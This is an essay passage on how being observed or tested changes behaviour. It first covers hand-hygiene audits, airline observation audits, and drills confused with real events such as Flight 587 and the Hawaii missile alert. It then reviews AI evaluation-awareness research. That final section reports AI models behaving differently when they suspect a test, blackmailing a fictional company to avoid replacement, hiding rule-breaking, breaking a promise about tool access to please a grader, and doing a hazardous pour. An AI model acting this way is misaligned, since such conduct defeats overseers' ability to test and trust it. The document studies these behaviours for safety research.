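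*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared hand cleaning recorded by open and secret observers at a hospital in Taiwan. Most of the open observers were nurses with an official role, and most of the secret ones were medical students, who memorized what they saw on ward rounds and wrote it down later. The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, place and time. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the required occasions in front of open observers and 55% in front of secret ones. The published counts imply a gap of 23.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21 to 26. The interval doesn't allow for any difference in how the two kinds of observer judged what they saw, although both had the same training.

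The effect was much larger for nurses than for doctors. Under open observation, nurses cleaned their hands 84% of the time and doctors 68%, so a hospital would conclude that its doctors needed training more. Under secret observation, the figures were 54% for nurses and 57% for doctors, which are too close to say which group did better, so open observation lacked even relative validity for this comparison.

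In the newest study, *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) fitted a German intensive care unit with dispensers that reported every use over Wi-Fi. On ten mornings, a student openly watched two of the rooms. Staff cleaned their hands an average of 3.9 times per patient per hour while the student was there, and 2.6 times on comparison mornings when nobody watched. The rate returned to its earlier level as soon as each session ended.

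The student saw staff follow the rules on 70% of the required occasions. Rahe and colleagues estimate that the figure was 53% without an observer, because uses fell by 24%. But a drop from 3.9 to 2.6 is one third, which would put the figure at about 47%. By either estimate, staff with years of training and feedback skipped many cleanings they knew were necessary.

| Place and measure | With an open observer | Without one |
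|---|---|---|
| Canada, uses per dispenser per hour | 3.75 | 1.48 |
| Taiwan, share of required occasions | 78% | 55% |
| Brazil, share of required occasions | 71% | 40% |
| Germany, uses per patient per hour | 3.9 | 2.6 |

The Brazilian figures come from *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, which describes an intensive care unit in São Paulo where an infrared system detected when staff should clean their hands and whether they did. While human observers were present, they recorded 65% compliance and the system recorded 71%. Since the system's figure was not lower than theirs, the 40% it recorded at other times probably reflects a real drop. Night shifts may explain some of the drop, because the system ran around the clock and the observers did not.

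Hand cleaning may be unusually sensitive to observation. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, an expert review, lists three conditions that increase the effect of observation: many chances to comply, a low usual rate of compliance, and a rule that is easy to follow. A nurse who notices an auditor can clean her hands within seconds. A surgeon who notices a camera can't quickly get better at finding a tumor's edge, but she can easily hold the "time out" she sometimes skips.

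### Hospitals during inspection weeks

A nurse who cleans her hands for an auditor may be no more careful about anything else. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) looks for a broader effect of inspections by counting patient deaths. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without announcing the date. Hospitals don't choose the week, so patients who arrive during an inspection should be much like those who arrive just before or after it.

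The researchers used records of older and disabled patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. They compared 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. Patients in the two groups were similar in age, illness and treatment.

| Deaths within 30 days of admission | Inspection weeks | Other weeks | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
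|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 points (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 points (−0.74 to −0.03) |

If inspection caused the difference, an adjusted fall of 0.12 percentage points means about 290 fewer deaths among the patients admitted in inspection weeks. The confidence interval runs from about 25 to 540, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. To check further against chance, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times and recalculated the change in mortality each time. The real fall was larger than 99.5% of the results from shuffled dates.

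It is harder to say what the staff did differently. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of one common hospital infection, in deaths from in-hospital cardiac arrest, or in two standard measures of patient safety. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, they suggested that doctors and nurses became more vigilant in general because they were being watched closely. That would be caution in the full sense, well beyond what the auditors saw in the Canadian hallways. But senior doctors may also have spent more time on the wards that week, which would have added skill as well as care.

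### Whether crews fly normally in front of an observer

The hospital results give a reason to doubt LOSA, which relies on crews behaving normally when the observer can't harm their careers. The German observer was a student, yet staff cleaned their hands about 50% more often when the student was watching. Over the years, a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded even higher rates in the same unit, between 80% and 85%, so the observer's standing seems to matter. Using ordinary pilots rather than examiners as observers probably reduces the effect but is unlikely to remove it.

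LOSA's defenders can answer that crews get used to being watched. According to Flight Safety Foundation, pilots at Continental accepted the first audit because it could not lead to punishment, and most openly welcomed observers in later audits. Klinect says that some crews even talk in front of the observer about breaking a procedure. Pilots would be unlikely to do that if they feared a bad report.

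However, professionals who like an observer do not necessarily ignore the observer. An airline audits its crews only every few years, so most pilots have little chance to get used to being audited. Wu and colleagues note that hospitals have no standard method for getting staff used to observers, and Rahe and colleagues found that being observed had a strong effect even in a hospital that had been observing hand cleaning for many years.

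The likely effect of being observed strengthens LOSA's main finding. If crews are on their best behavior with an observer, they break rules at least as often without one, so the 49% is a minimum, apart from the cases in which observers mistook a slip for a choice. An airline could not use the same reasoning to show that its crews were careful, because a low rate of rule-breaking in an audit could mean either that the pilots follow the rules or that they did so only because an observer was there.

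Flight recorders allow a partial check on whether observers change how crews fly, because they run on every flight and pilots soon have little reason to think about them. Flight Safety Foundation cites studies by Airbus and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in which 3% to 4% of approaches were unstable and crews went around in 2% to 3% of those cases. LOSA observers recorded nearly the same rates, 4% and 3%. Airlines usually count unstable approaches from flight-recorder data. If these studies did the same, the observers did little to change how crews flew the approach or how readily they abandoned it.

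The check is not very precise because it rests on only about 24 go-arounds. About 4% of the 20,000 flights, or 800, had unstable approaches, and crews went around in about 3% of those. The underlying rate for observed crews could be anywhere from about 2% to 4%, so observers might still have raised it considerably. The two sets of data may also cover different airlines.

Recorders also miss much of what LOSA measures. A recorder stores the aircraft's speed and height, but it can't show whether the first officer read the checklist or recited it from memory. The observer effect is probably strongest for easy, visible acts like reading a checklist or cleaning one's hands. Close agreement on landings therefore doesn't show that crews also make their callouts as usual when observed.

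### Reducing the observer effect

Observer audits and recorder data are more useful together. After Continental trained every pilot in managing errors, its second audit, in 2000, found 70% fewer approaches that broke the airline's criteria than its first, in 1996. Pilots may have flown better, or they may have learned what the observers were looking for. *AC 120-90* (2006), the FAA's guide to LOSA, suggests using recorder data between audits. If an audit finds too many unstable approaches and the airline tightens its procedures, the data can track whether crews follow them in the years before the next audit. Comparing the recorder data with the next audit would then reveal an improvement that appears only in front of observers.

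Hospitals can hide the observer, which is impossible in a cockpit. In one trial, *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, observers stood in the hallway with a cover story. They stayed for only 15 minutes at a time because earlier work had found that staff began to clean their hands more often after about that long. Perhaps the staff had started to wonder why the observer was there. If so, longer visits make people more suspicious before they get used to being watched.

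Staff who discover that they were secretly observed may also stop trusting the people who run the observations, and then hide mistakes they would otherwise have reported. LOSA's developers wanted to avoid this. Automatic recording doesn't surprise staff who know about it, but they must also trust that managers won't use the recordings to punish individuals.

The studies of hand cleaning show that subtracting a fixed amount from results obtained with a visible observer is unreliable. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the correction would have to be 30 points for nurses but 11 for doctors, and 41 points in outpatient clinics but 11 in intensive care. In the German unit, it would have to be larger for the specialist's observations than for the student's. To find the right corrections, a hospital would have to measure unobserved behavior for each group and each kind of observer, and it would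 then have little need for them.

### Grades and imaginary stakes

Professionals can look less careful in an ungraded drill than they are at work because nothing real is at stake, as in the lotteries for imaginary money. If the drill is graded and the examiner rewards careful behavior, as an auditor does in a hospital hallway, they can look more careful than they are at work.

Suppose a pilot abandons 30% of her bad landing approaches in ordinary flights. In an ungraded simulator session she might abandon only 20%, because she is curious whether she can save the landing. With an examiner watching, she might abandon 90%. An airline that knew only the last figure would think she abandons bad approaches three times as often as she does in ordinary flights. A more realistic simulator would not fix this, because the examiner would still be there.

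The airline could have the same pilots fly the same bad approaches in the simulator with and without a grade, then compare both sets of results with recorder data from their ordinary flights. This would separate the effect of being graded from the effect of facing no real consequences. Only the recorder data measure typical performance directly, and developers can collect similar data by sampling an AI model's real use.

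## Training accidents, carried-over habits and exercises confused with real events

Counting abandoned landings or hand cleanings shows how often professionals take a precaution, but not what they believed at the time. Accident investigators try to work that out from recordings, equipment tests and interviews. A good investigation can establish that training or a drill led to harm in a particular way. It can't establish how often this happens, because agencies investigate failures and not harmless cases, such as a pilot who learns a bad habit in a simulator but never has occasion to use it, or someone who mistakes a drill for a real event until a colleague corrects her.

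### The simulator exercise behind Flight 587

On November 12, 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York behind a Boeing 747 and flew into its wake, the turbulent air that trails behind a large airplane. The first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder pedals fully one way and then the other until the tail fin broke off. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died.

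The rudder is a hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. Pilots normally roll an airliner by turning a wheel that moves panels on the wings. The rudder also rolls the aircraft, but only after a delay, and airline pilots rarely use it except to land in a crosswind or control the aircraft after an engine failure. *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines why this pilot used the rudder so forcefully, and part of its explanation concerns a training course.

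American had begun developing the course, the Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, in 1996, after a review of ten years of accidents found that loss of control was the leading cause. In one simulator exercise, the instructor told pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet and warned them about its wake. The simulator shook slightly and rolled about 10 degrees one way, then past 90 degrees the other way.

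To make sure the roll went that far, American had programmed the simulator to disable the pilot's roll and rudder controls until the aircraft had banked 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. Pilots did not know this, and instructors told them to react quickly.

| | Simulator exercise | Flight 587 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Takeoff behind a heavy jet, which some instructors called a 747 | Takeoff behind a 747 |
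| Disturbance | Roll of more than 90 degrees | Would have added about 10 degrees to a 23-degree bank |
| Effect of the controls | None at first | Immediate roll |
| Full pedal movement at about 240 knots | 10.3 to 18.9 degrees | 7.9 degrees |

In December 2002, six pilots working with the investigators tried the exercise. On the first attempt, after a briefing that recommended some rudder, all six turned the wheel fully and pressed a pedal. They then tried four set techniques, from partial wheel with no rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees with every technique, so full rudder did no worse than no rudder. Pilots had little reason to limit their use of rudder, because nothing could break and the simulator could not reproduce the sideways forces that would have warned them in an aircraft.

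The classroom teaching about the rudder was more careful but inconsistent. A 1997 booklet called the rudder the most effective way to roll the aircraft when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. In a video from the same year, the instructor told pilots to apply the rudder smoothly and in small amounts, and warned that too much could cause a loss of control. One of American's managers wrote that year of "grave concerns" about the course and thought its simulator sessions would probably give pilots false confidence. Boeing, Airbus and the FAA jointly called the program excellent but objected to its emphasis on the rudder. American replied that it did not teach pilots to use the rudder first or on its own.

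The first officer took the simulator training four times between 1997 and 2000. A captain who had flown with him in a Boeing 727 recalled the first officer once using the pedals aggressively in another aircraft's wake. When the captain questioned him, he insisted that he was following the course's instructions for leveling the wings.

Before Flight 587 took off, the first officer asked his captain whether he was happy with the distance to the 747. Soon after takeoff, the aircraft met a mild wake, and the first officer turned the wheel rapidly left and right. When a similar wake arrived 15 seconds later, he turned the wheel right and pressed the right pedal. The aircraft rolled and swung sharply to the right. The controls had not made it do this in the early part of the exercise. According to the NTSB, he probably blamed the wake for a motion he was causing, and pressed the opposite pedal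 to correct it. He kept reversing until the fin broke, 6.5 seconds after he first pressed a pedal. If he had stopped before then, the aircraft would have straightened by itself.

The first officer did not survive, so the NTSB had to infer his beliefs from his movements, his training and what colleagues remembered. If the NTSB is right, he was trying hard to prevent an accident, but the exercise had probably exaggerated the danger and hidden the risk of the remedy. In pilots' reports from 1988 to 1999, wakes usually rolled airliners of this size by 30 degrees or less, and never by more than 60.

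### Training or design

The NTSB concluded that the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" use of the rudder caused the fatal loads. It listed the design of the rudder system and elements of the course as contributing factors. At 240 knots, the pedals moved only about 30% as far before reaching their stops as they did when pilots checked the rudder on the ground, and they needed less force than in any other airliner the investigators compared. A pilot could therefore apply full rudder while thinking he was using a third of it.

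The five board members voted three to two to put the design ahead of the training. Carol Carmody, joined by Richard Healing, objected that the rudder system had caused no trouble in some 16 million hours of testing and flying until a pilot who had taken this course used it. She added that staff had found no example of unusual rudder use by the first officer before he took the course. Another member, Debbie Hersman, replied that other American pilots had taken the same training without making the same mistake, according to Fox News' *Controversy Over Flight 587 Crash Continues*.

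Hersman's point shows that the course was not enough to cause the accident by itself, but the course could still have contributed. If the training raised the chance of a fatal overreaction from one in 100 million flights to one in 10 million, such an accident would be ten times as likely, yet almost every pilot who took the course would retire without one. Carmody's argument has a similar weakness, because a single crash can't show how much the course raised the risk. In a separate set of 33 reported upsets, most of them caused by wakes, pilots elsewhere also used the rudder in 11.

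American changed the exercise after the crash. The instructor now tilts the simulated aircraft, freezes it so the pilot can study the situation, then hands over control for the recovery. Instructors no longer mention a heavy jet. The NTSB suggested that a simulator without motion, or even a simple screen, might be safer for this kind of lesson because it would be less likely to teach something false. For the same reason, a tester should be wary of a simulator that is convincing in most respects but inaccurately shows what happens when someone overreacts.

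### The missile alert in Hawaii

On January 13, 2018, a warning officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency apparently mistook a drill for a real attack and warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way. The first officer of Flight 587, by contrast, knew that he was in a real aircraft.

*Remarks of James Wiley* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alert systems. The midnight shift supervisor decided to run a missile drill without notice during the change to the day shift, because responding well would be hard then. He told the day supervisor, who thought the drill was only for the outgoing officers and so was not there to oversee it.

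At 8:05 a.m. the midnight supervisor called the day shift, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it departed from the drill script and used the text of a real alert, including "this is not a drill".

Three officers heard the recording over a speakerphone. One of them later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". At 8:07 he opened a menu that contained both test and live alerts and chose a live one. The software prompted him to confirm, and he clicked "yes". A minute later the alert sounded on his own phone. The agency took until 8:45 to send a correction through the same systems.

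The evidence for what he believed is weaker than the evidence for the sequence of events. He refused to speak to the FCC's investigators, so in January they could not rule out that he had known it was a drill and picked the wrong alert. Like Milgram's participants, who said only afterward whether they had believed the electric shocks were real, he had a motive to give the more flattering account. But he correctly remembered a phrase that should not have been in the recording. The FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, accepted that he thought the threat was real. According to Tri States Public Radio (2018), the state found that he had confused drills with real events before.

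If he did believe the missile was real, sending the alert quickly was the cautious choice, since people needed time to find shelter. His mistake was not checking with the colleagues who had heard the same message. They said they had recognized it as an exercise, so asking one of them would probably have prevented the alert.

The agency had made such a mistake easy. Staff used the same software and log-in for drills and real alerts, and the confirmation message was identical for both. Other agencies commonly keep tests on a separate screen or in a separate program, and some software marks tests with colors or watermarks. The agency's rules also let one person warn the whole state without a second opinion, a gap that applied to real emergencies as well as drills.

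Wiley also criticized the number of drills that the agency ran without notice, which other agencies reserve for special circumstances. Drills without notice are a better test of how people will respond, because people who expect an emergency tend to handle it better, as pilots did in the simulator experiments on surprise. But surprising people is more dangerous outside a simulator, where their mistakes can have real effects. The officer in Hawaii was surprised while sitting at a terminal that could reach every phone in the state.

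### "Is this real-world or exercise?"

On the morning of September 11, 2001, US air defense staff had to decide whether a real attack was part of an exercise. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which protects US and Canadian airspace, was running an exercise called Vigilant Guardian.

At 8:37 a.m. on September 11, 2001, air traffic controllers in Boston telephoned NORAD's northeast sector to report a hijacked aircraft heading for New York and ask for fighters. According to the transcript published by the 9/11 Commission, the sector replied, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The caller answered that it was neither an exercise nor a test. The sector then ordered two fighters in Massachusetts to battle stations, which meant preparing to take off.

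A former Commission staff member, writing in oredigger61's *9-11*, recalls that the doubt was gone "in seconds" and that the exercise did not interfere with the response. The exercise was a series of separate events, and oredigger61 reports that none was under way in the sector when Boston called. NORAD did not formally end all exercise activity until 10:03, but before then its staff only had to clear some simulated aircraft from their radar screens.

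The question about the exercise took up very little of the nine minutes' notice that the military had, and the main delays had other causes. The Boston controller had recognized the hijacking at about 8:25, more than twelve minutes before the military heard of it. The official procedure required approval at several levels of government, and Boston reached the sector as early as it did only by bypassing the procedure. The hijackers had also switched off the device that identifies an aircraft to controllers, so the sector did not know where to send its fighters. The fighters were in the air at 8:53, about seven minutes after the hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center.

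Past exercises may have done more harm through their assumptions. NORAD had practiced against terrorists who used aircraft as weapons, but its planners assumed the aircraft would come from abroad, leaving time to identify them and send fighters. The Commission found that the hijacking procedures did not fit the attacks at all. It did not try to measure how differently the staff would have acted had they practiced for an attack from within the country.

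The person who took the call in the northeast sector had as much reason for doubt as the officer in Hawaii, and resolved it by asking someone who knew. Asking takes little effort, but it works only if people can trust the reply.

### A real fire in a practice rescue

Some drills are dangerous, and everyone involved knows it. In late September 2001, Bradley Golden, a 19-year-old who had recently joined the volunteer fire department in Lairdsville, New York, died in a training exercise in an empty house. He was upstairs, playing a trapped firefighter for others to rescue. When an officer lit a foam-filled sofa bed on the ground floor, the fire spread rapidly up the stairs. Two other firefighters were injured.

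The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal agency that investigates firefighters' deaths, compared the exercise with NFPA 1403, the national standard for live-fire training. The standard already forbade using a person as the victim inside a burning building. It also requires a safety officer, a walk-through of the building beforehand, an agreed evacuation signal, and limits on what instructors may burn. The standard is binding only where a government or fire department adopts it.

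At a real fire, officers try to get people out from above the flames. In the Lairdsville exercise, they put an inexperienced volunteer in that position and then lit the fire below him, presumably because they expected to control it. The rescue was pretend, but the smoke and heat were as dangerous as in any house fire, and the volunteer died. Staeheli's complaint that safety rules make infantry training unrealistic has to be weighed against deaths like this one.

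### Words that mark an exercise, and barriers that don't depend on words

Many professions use set phrases to distinguish practice from real events. Military staff begin and end practice messages with "exercise", as the Hawaii recording did. British troops say "no duff" to report a real casualty or emergency during an exercise. According to the Associated Press article *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018), the FCC advised government workers not to say "this is not a drill" when they practice sending alerts.

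The advice matters because a phrase like this loses its value if people also use it in drills. Suppose that one warning call in 100 is real, and that every real call includes the words "this is not a drill". If drills never include them, anyone who hears them can be certain that the emergency is real. If one drill in ten includes them, that adds about ten false uses for every real one, so only about one in 11 calls with the phrase will be real. Staff who learn this from experience may hesitate when a missile is really coming.

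Other safeguards deal with danger that arises during the exercise. Any American fighter pilot in a practice fight can stop it by calling "knock it off." A trainee who would be embarrassed to question an instructor's plan can make the call without arguing. Armies and fire departments also appoint safety officers, who take no part in the exercise and can end it. Someone still has to notice the danger in time, which is difficult if a fire climbs a staircase in seconds.

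Physical separation protects people even when they misunderstand the situation. Armies keep live ammunition away from exercises that use blanks, and the US military paints many of its practice munitions blue. Police trainers search everyone for live weapons before officers point guns at each other in a staged scene. A soldier who wrongly thinks the enemy is real can't shoot anyone with a rifle that holds only blanks. A similar barrier would also contain an AI agent whose testers had told it the wrong thing about its surroundings.

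Hawaii adopted both kinds of safeguard. Its emergency agency asked the software vendor to separate tests from live alerts more clearly, and decided to give supervisors advance notice of every drill. Two qualified officers must now approve each alert and each test. If each officer misreads one message in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will misread the same message only once in 10,000. Shared mistakes are more likely when both officers hear the same confusing recording. On the morning of the false alert, though, the other officers had understood the message, so requiring a second approval would probably have prevented the alert.

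## Experiments on AI models that believe they are being tested

An accident happens once, and investigators can only infer what the people involved believed. Researchers can run an AI model through the same situation thousands of times and change one detail, or even the model's internal activity. That gives them far more control than Milgram had over his participants' beliefs. They still struggle to find out what a model believes, and their results conflict on whether models act more cautiously when they believe they are being tested.

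### Three ways to study suspicion

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognize a test is to ask it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) showed chat transcripts to 37 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and asked which transcripts came from tests. Twenty-four models did better than chance. Given one test transcript and one non-test transcript, the best model would pick out the test about 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people in earlier work.

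Some of these models recognized tests by their format rather than their purpose. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which real requests could look like exam questions and tests could look like casual chat, the best score fell to 62%, and several models did no better than guessing. A more basic problem is that asking a model whether it is being tested may plant the suspicion, so its answer does not show whether it thought about a test while it was working.

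A second method looks for suspicion without asking the model about it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers have another model search this text for unprompted remarks such as "This appears to be a test." This misses any suspicion that the tested model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested two successive models from the developer Anthropic. When the institute asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so the newer model would have seemed less suspicious to anyone who read only the reasoning.

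A model can also keep behaving differently in tests when its reasoning no longer mentions them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests. They then resampled the models' reasoning until they could find no mention of a test. The difference in style remained, at 7 percentage points in their main model and 65 in a smaller one.

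The third method is to change something and watch what the model does. Researchers may alter a cue in the prompt, for example by swapping a plausible web address for an obviously invented one. They may also use steering, which means finding a pattern of internal activity that differs between test-like and real-looking prompts, then strengthening or weakening it while the model works. Only this method can show that suspicion causes a change in behavior, but the intervention may change other things too. A new cue can make the task itself less harmful. Strong steering can damage the model, and in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* it sometimes produced empty answers. The same paper compared the internal pattern with stated suspicion, prompt by prompt, and the two hardly matched, with a correlation no higher than 0.19 in any of six models.

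Donnelly and colleagues studied whether a model's internal activity reveals unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. They trained a model to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it thought it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of tools they used to read its internal activity could reliably predict which answers would contain the sign. However, the sign worked much better on exam questions than on agents' tasks. It appeared in almost every answer to one multiple-choice test, but in only 0.4% of runs in a set of workplace scenarios, even when the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about agents, whose caution matters most.

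### Blackmail in runs that the model called real

The best-known comparison comes from a study of "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic published in June 2025. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes how a model read emails at a fictional company and could discover that the company planned to replace it with another AI or was adopting a strategy that conflicted with the model's goals. In many runs the model acted against the company, sometimes by blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test.

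If the belief caused the difference, tests make this model look more cautious than it would be in deployment. But Anthropic did not assign the belief. The model produced both its statement about whether it was being tested and its decision, so something else could have influenced both. In one run, the model might focus on how conveniently the emails supply a threat and a secret to exploit. That could lead it to call the scenario a test and also to consider other options, such as writing to a manager. In another run, it might focus on the deadline and neither call the scenario a test nor consider other options.

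Some of the doubts that Milgram's participants reported may have been excuses made up afterward, but that explanation doesn't easily fit the blackmail result. A model looking for an excuse would call the scenario a test in the runs where it blackmailed, and Claude Opus 4 called it a test mainly in the runs where it didn't. This makes it somewhat more plausible that believing the scenario was a test made the model less likely to blackmail, but it does not rule out a common cause.

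The pattern also appears outside blackmail scenarios. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remark on being tested also refuse more requests.

Later models recognized the blackmail scenarios so often that Anthropic stopped trusting the results. According to the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks), quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results because in all three scenarios the model often said it was being tested, and it probably suspected this in other runs without saying so. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but some of that progress may be due to models recognizing the tests rather than becoming less willing to blackmail.

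Other developers' models may have been less suspicious that they were being tested, or less likely to say so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned a test in scenarios of this type.

### Adding and removing the belief

Later in 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran an experiment that comes closer to showing that models behave differently because they believe they are being tested. They studied covert actions, in which a model breaks a rule or withholds information and hides that it has done so. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed statements about being tested from the models' reasoning, and less common when they added such statements.

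Anthropic got a similar result by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, weakening an internal signal for "fake or suspicious content" made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

These results are stronger evidence than the blackmail comparison because the researchers made the changes themselves, but they still leave some doubt about why the model behaved differently. A sentence like "this may be a test of my honesty" also reminds the model to be honest, so deleting it removes both the suspicion and the reminder.

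Steering has had the opposite effect on some other models. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem asked open-weight models to use software tools for harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript. The table shows how often three models carried out tasks framed as real. The figures come from a later presentation by Abdelnabi, in *The Challenge of Test Awareness in AI Evaluation*.

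| Model | No steering | Steered to suspect a test | Steered not to suspect a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen did more harm when they were more suspicious, perhaps because they assumed that nothing real was at stake. Qwen3 did twice as much harm when it was less suspicious, which is consistent with the Apollo and OpenAI experiment. A tester who knew only that a model suspected a test could not tell whether to adjust the model's results up or down.

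Without steering, all three models also carried out tasks more often when the tasks were framed as hypothetical, and QwQ did 69.7% of them. This is weak evidence that the models were less cautious, because the hypothetical request was for a transcript from "Test University", and a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Two other studies found little or no effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues, who added and removed statements of suspicion in the reasoning of open-weight models and saw at most small changes in their answers. *Trilemma* (2026) placed AI agents in a simulated workplace where they had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. Of 350 agents, 90 treated the people, the data or the situation as invented. Their rate of deception differed only slightly from that of the other agents,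 mostly because some models were overrepresented among the suspicious agents. If one model is both unusually suspicious and unusually honest, suspicion will correlate with honesty in the pooled figures even if it has no effect on behavior.

### What the model thinks the test is for

Some of the conflict may arise because researchers use one term for different suspicions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the reasoning of one open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, by what the model thought was being tested. The model complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries.

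*SayDo* (2026) tests how safely models control simulated robots. In one case, a robot's operator told the model to pour a liquid in a hazardous situation. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer. It then concluded that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

A model may also think its surroundings are fake without thinking that anyone is grading its conduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (2026) calls this simulation awareness. Simulation awareness can make a model look worse than it would be in deployment, whereas suspecting that it is being graded can make it look better.

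Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 models, both unchanged and with an added sentence about the situation. Telling the models that the situation was real lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 12.2%, and telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2%. Telling them that the situation was hypothetical raised compliance in a few mid-sized models, by up to 30 percentage points.

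Nayan and colleagues conclude that safety tests overstate how safely models behave in deployment. Their figures don't fully support this, because the models complied less when told the situation was real. But ordinary users seldom say that they are real, and a model might take such a claim as a sign of a test.

The study offers stronger evidence that spotting a test, changing behavior and responding to steering are largely separate. The researchers compared six measures of evaluation awareness across models, and only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. In that pair, models better at recognizing tests changed their compliance less when the framing changed (a correlation of −0.79). A high detection score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's caution will vary between a test and deployment. Most of these models were far smaller than the leading ones, which may behave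 differently.

### Models that learn to please the grader

A model that believes it is being tested has to guess what the grader will reward, and its training may teach it to aim for that. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The model might learn to do what its developer intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both lessons produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

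Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have recognized that as a test.

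Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues compare such rates by their odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), because a change of ten percentage points means more near 0% or 100% than near the middle. For the late version, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high [(0.87/0.13) ÷ (0.09/0.91)] when the model thought the grader rewarded finishing. For the early version, they were about twice as high. In a second scenario, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

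The promise not to use a tool resembles the access rules that an AI agent must follow at work. In a sandbox where the grader clearly rewarded following such rules, the late version would look trustworthy. In deployment, it might break them because it found no grader or decided that only finished tasks count.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training and were not the ones people used. Even before reading any documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as the copy that broke it 87% of the time. The invented documents also changed what the leadership wanted, so the gap shows the grader's influence relative to the leadership's. Still, the experiment shows that whether a model follows a rule can depend heavily on what it believes the grader rewards. The increase was less consistent in some coding tasks, where the researchers measured harmless choices such as single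 or double quotation marks.

### Pressures other than the belief in a test

An agent's belief that it is being tested is only one influence on its behavior. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, varied 12 features of workplace scenarios and collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 models to look for unsanctioned behavior, such as suppressing a message or dismissing a security incident. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and people's, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. Hinting that a person would review the model's actions was not among the largest effects, whereas the presence of auditors more than doubled hand cleaning in a Canadian hospital.

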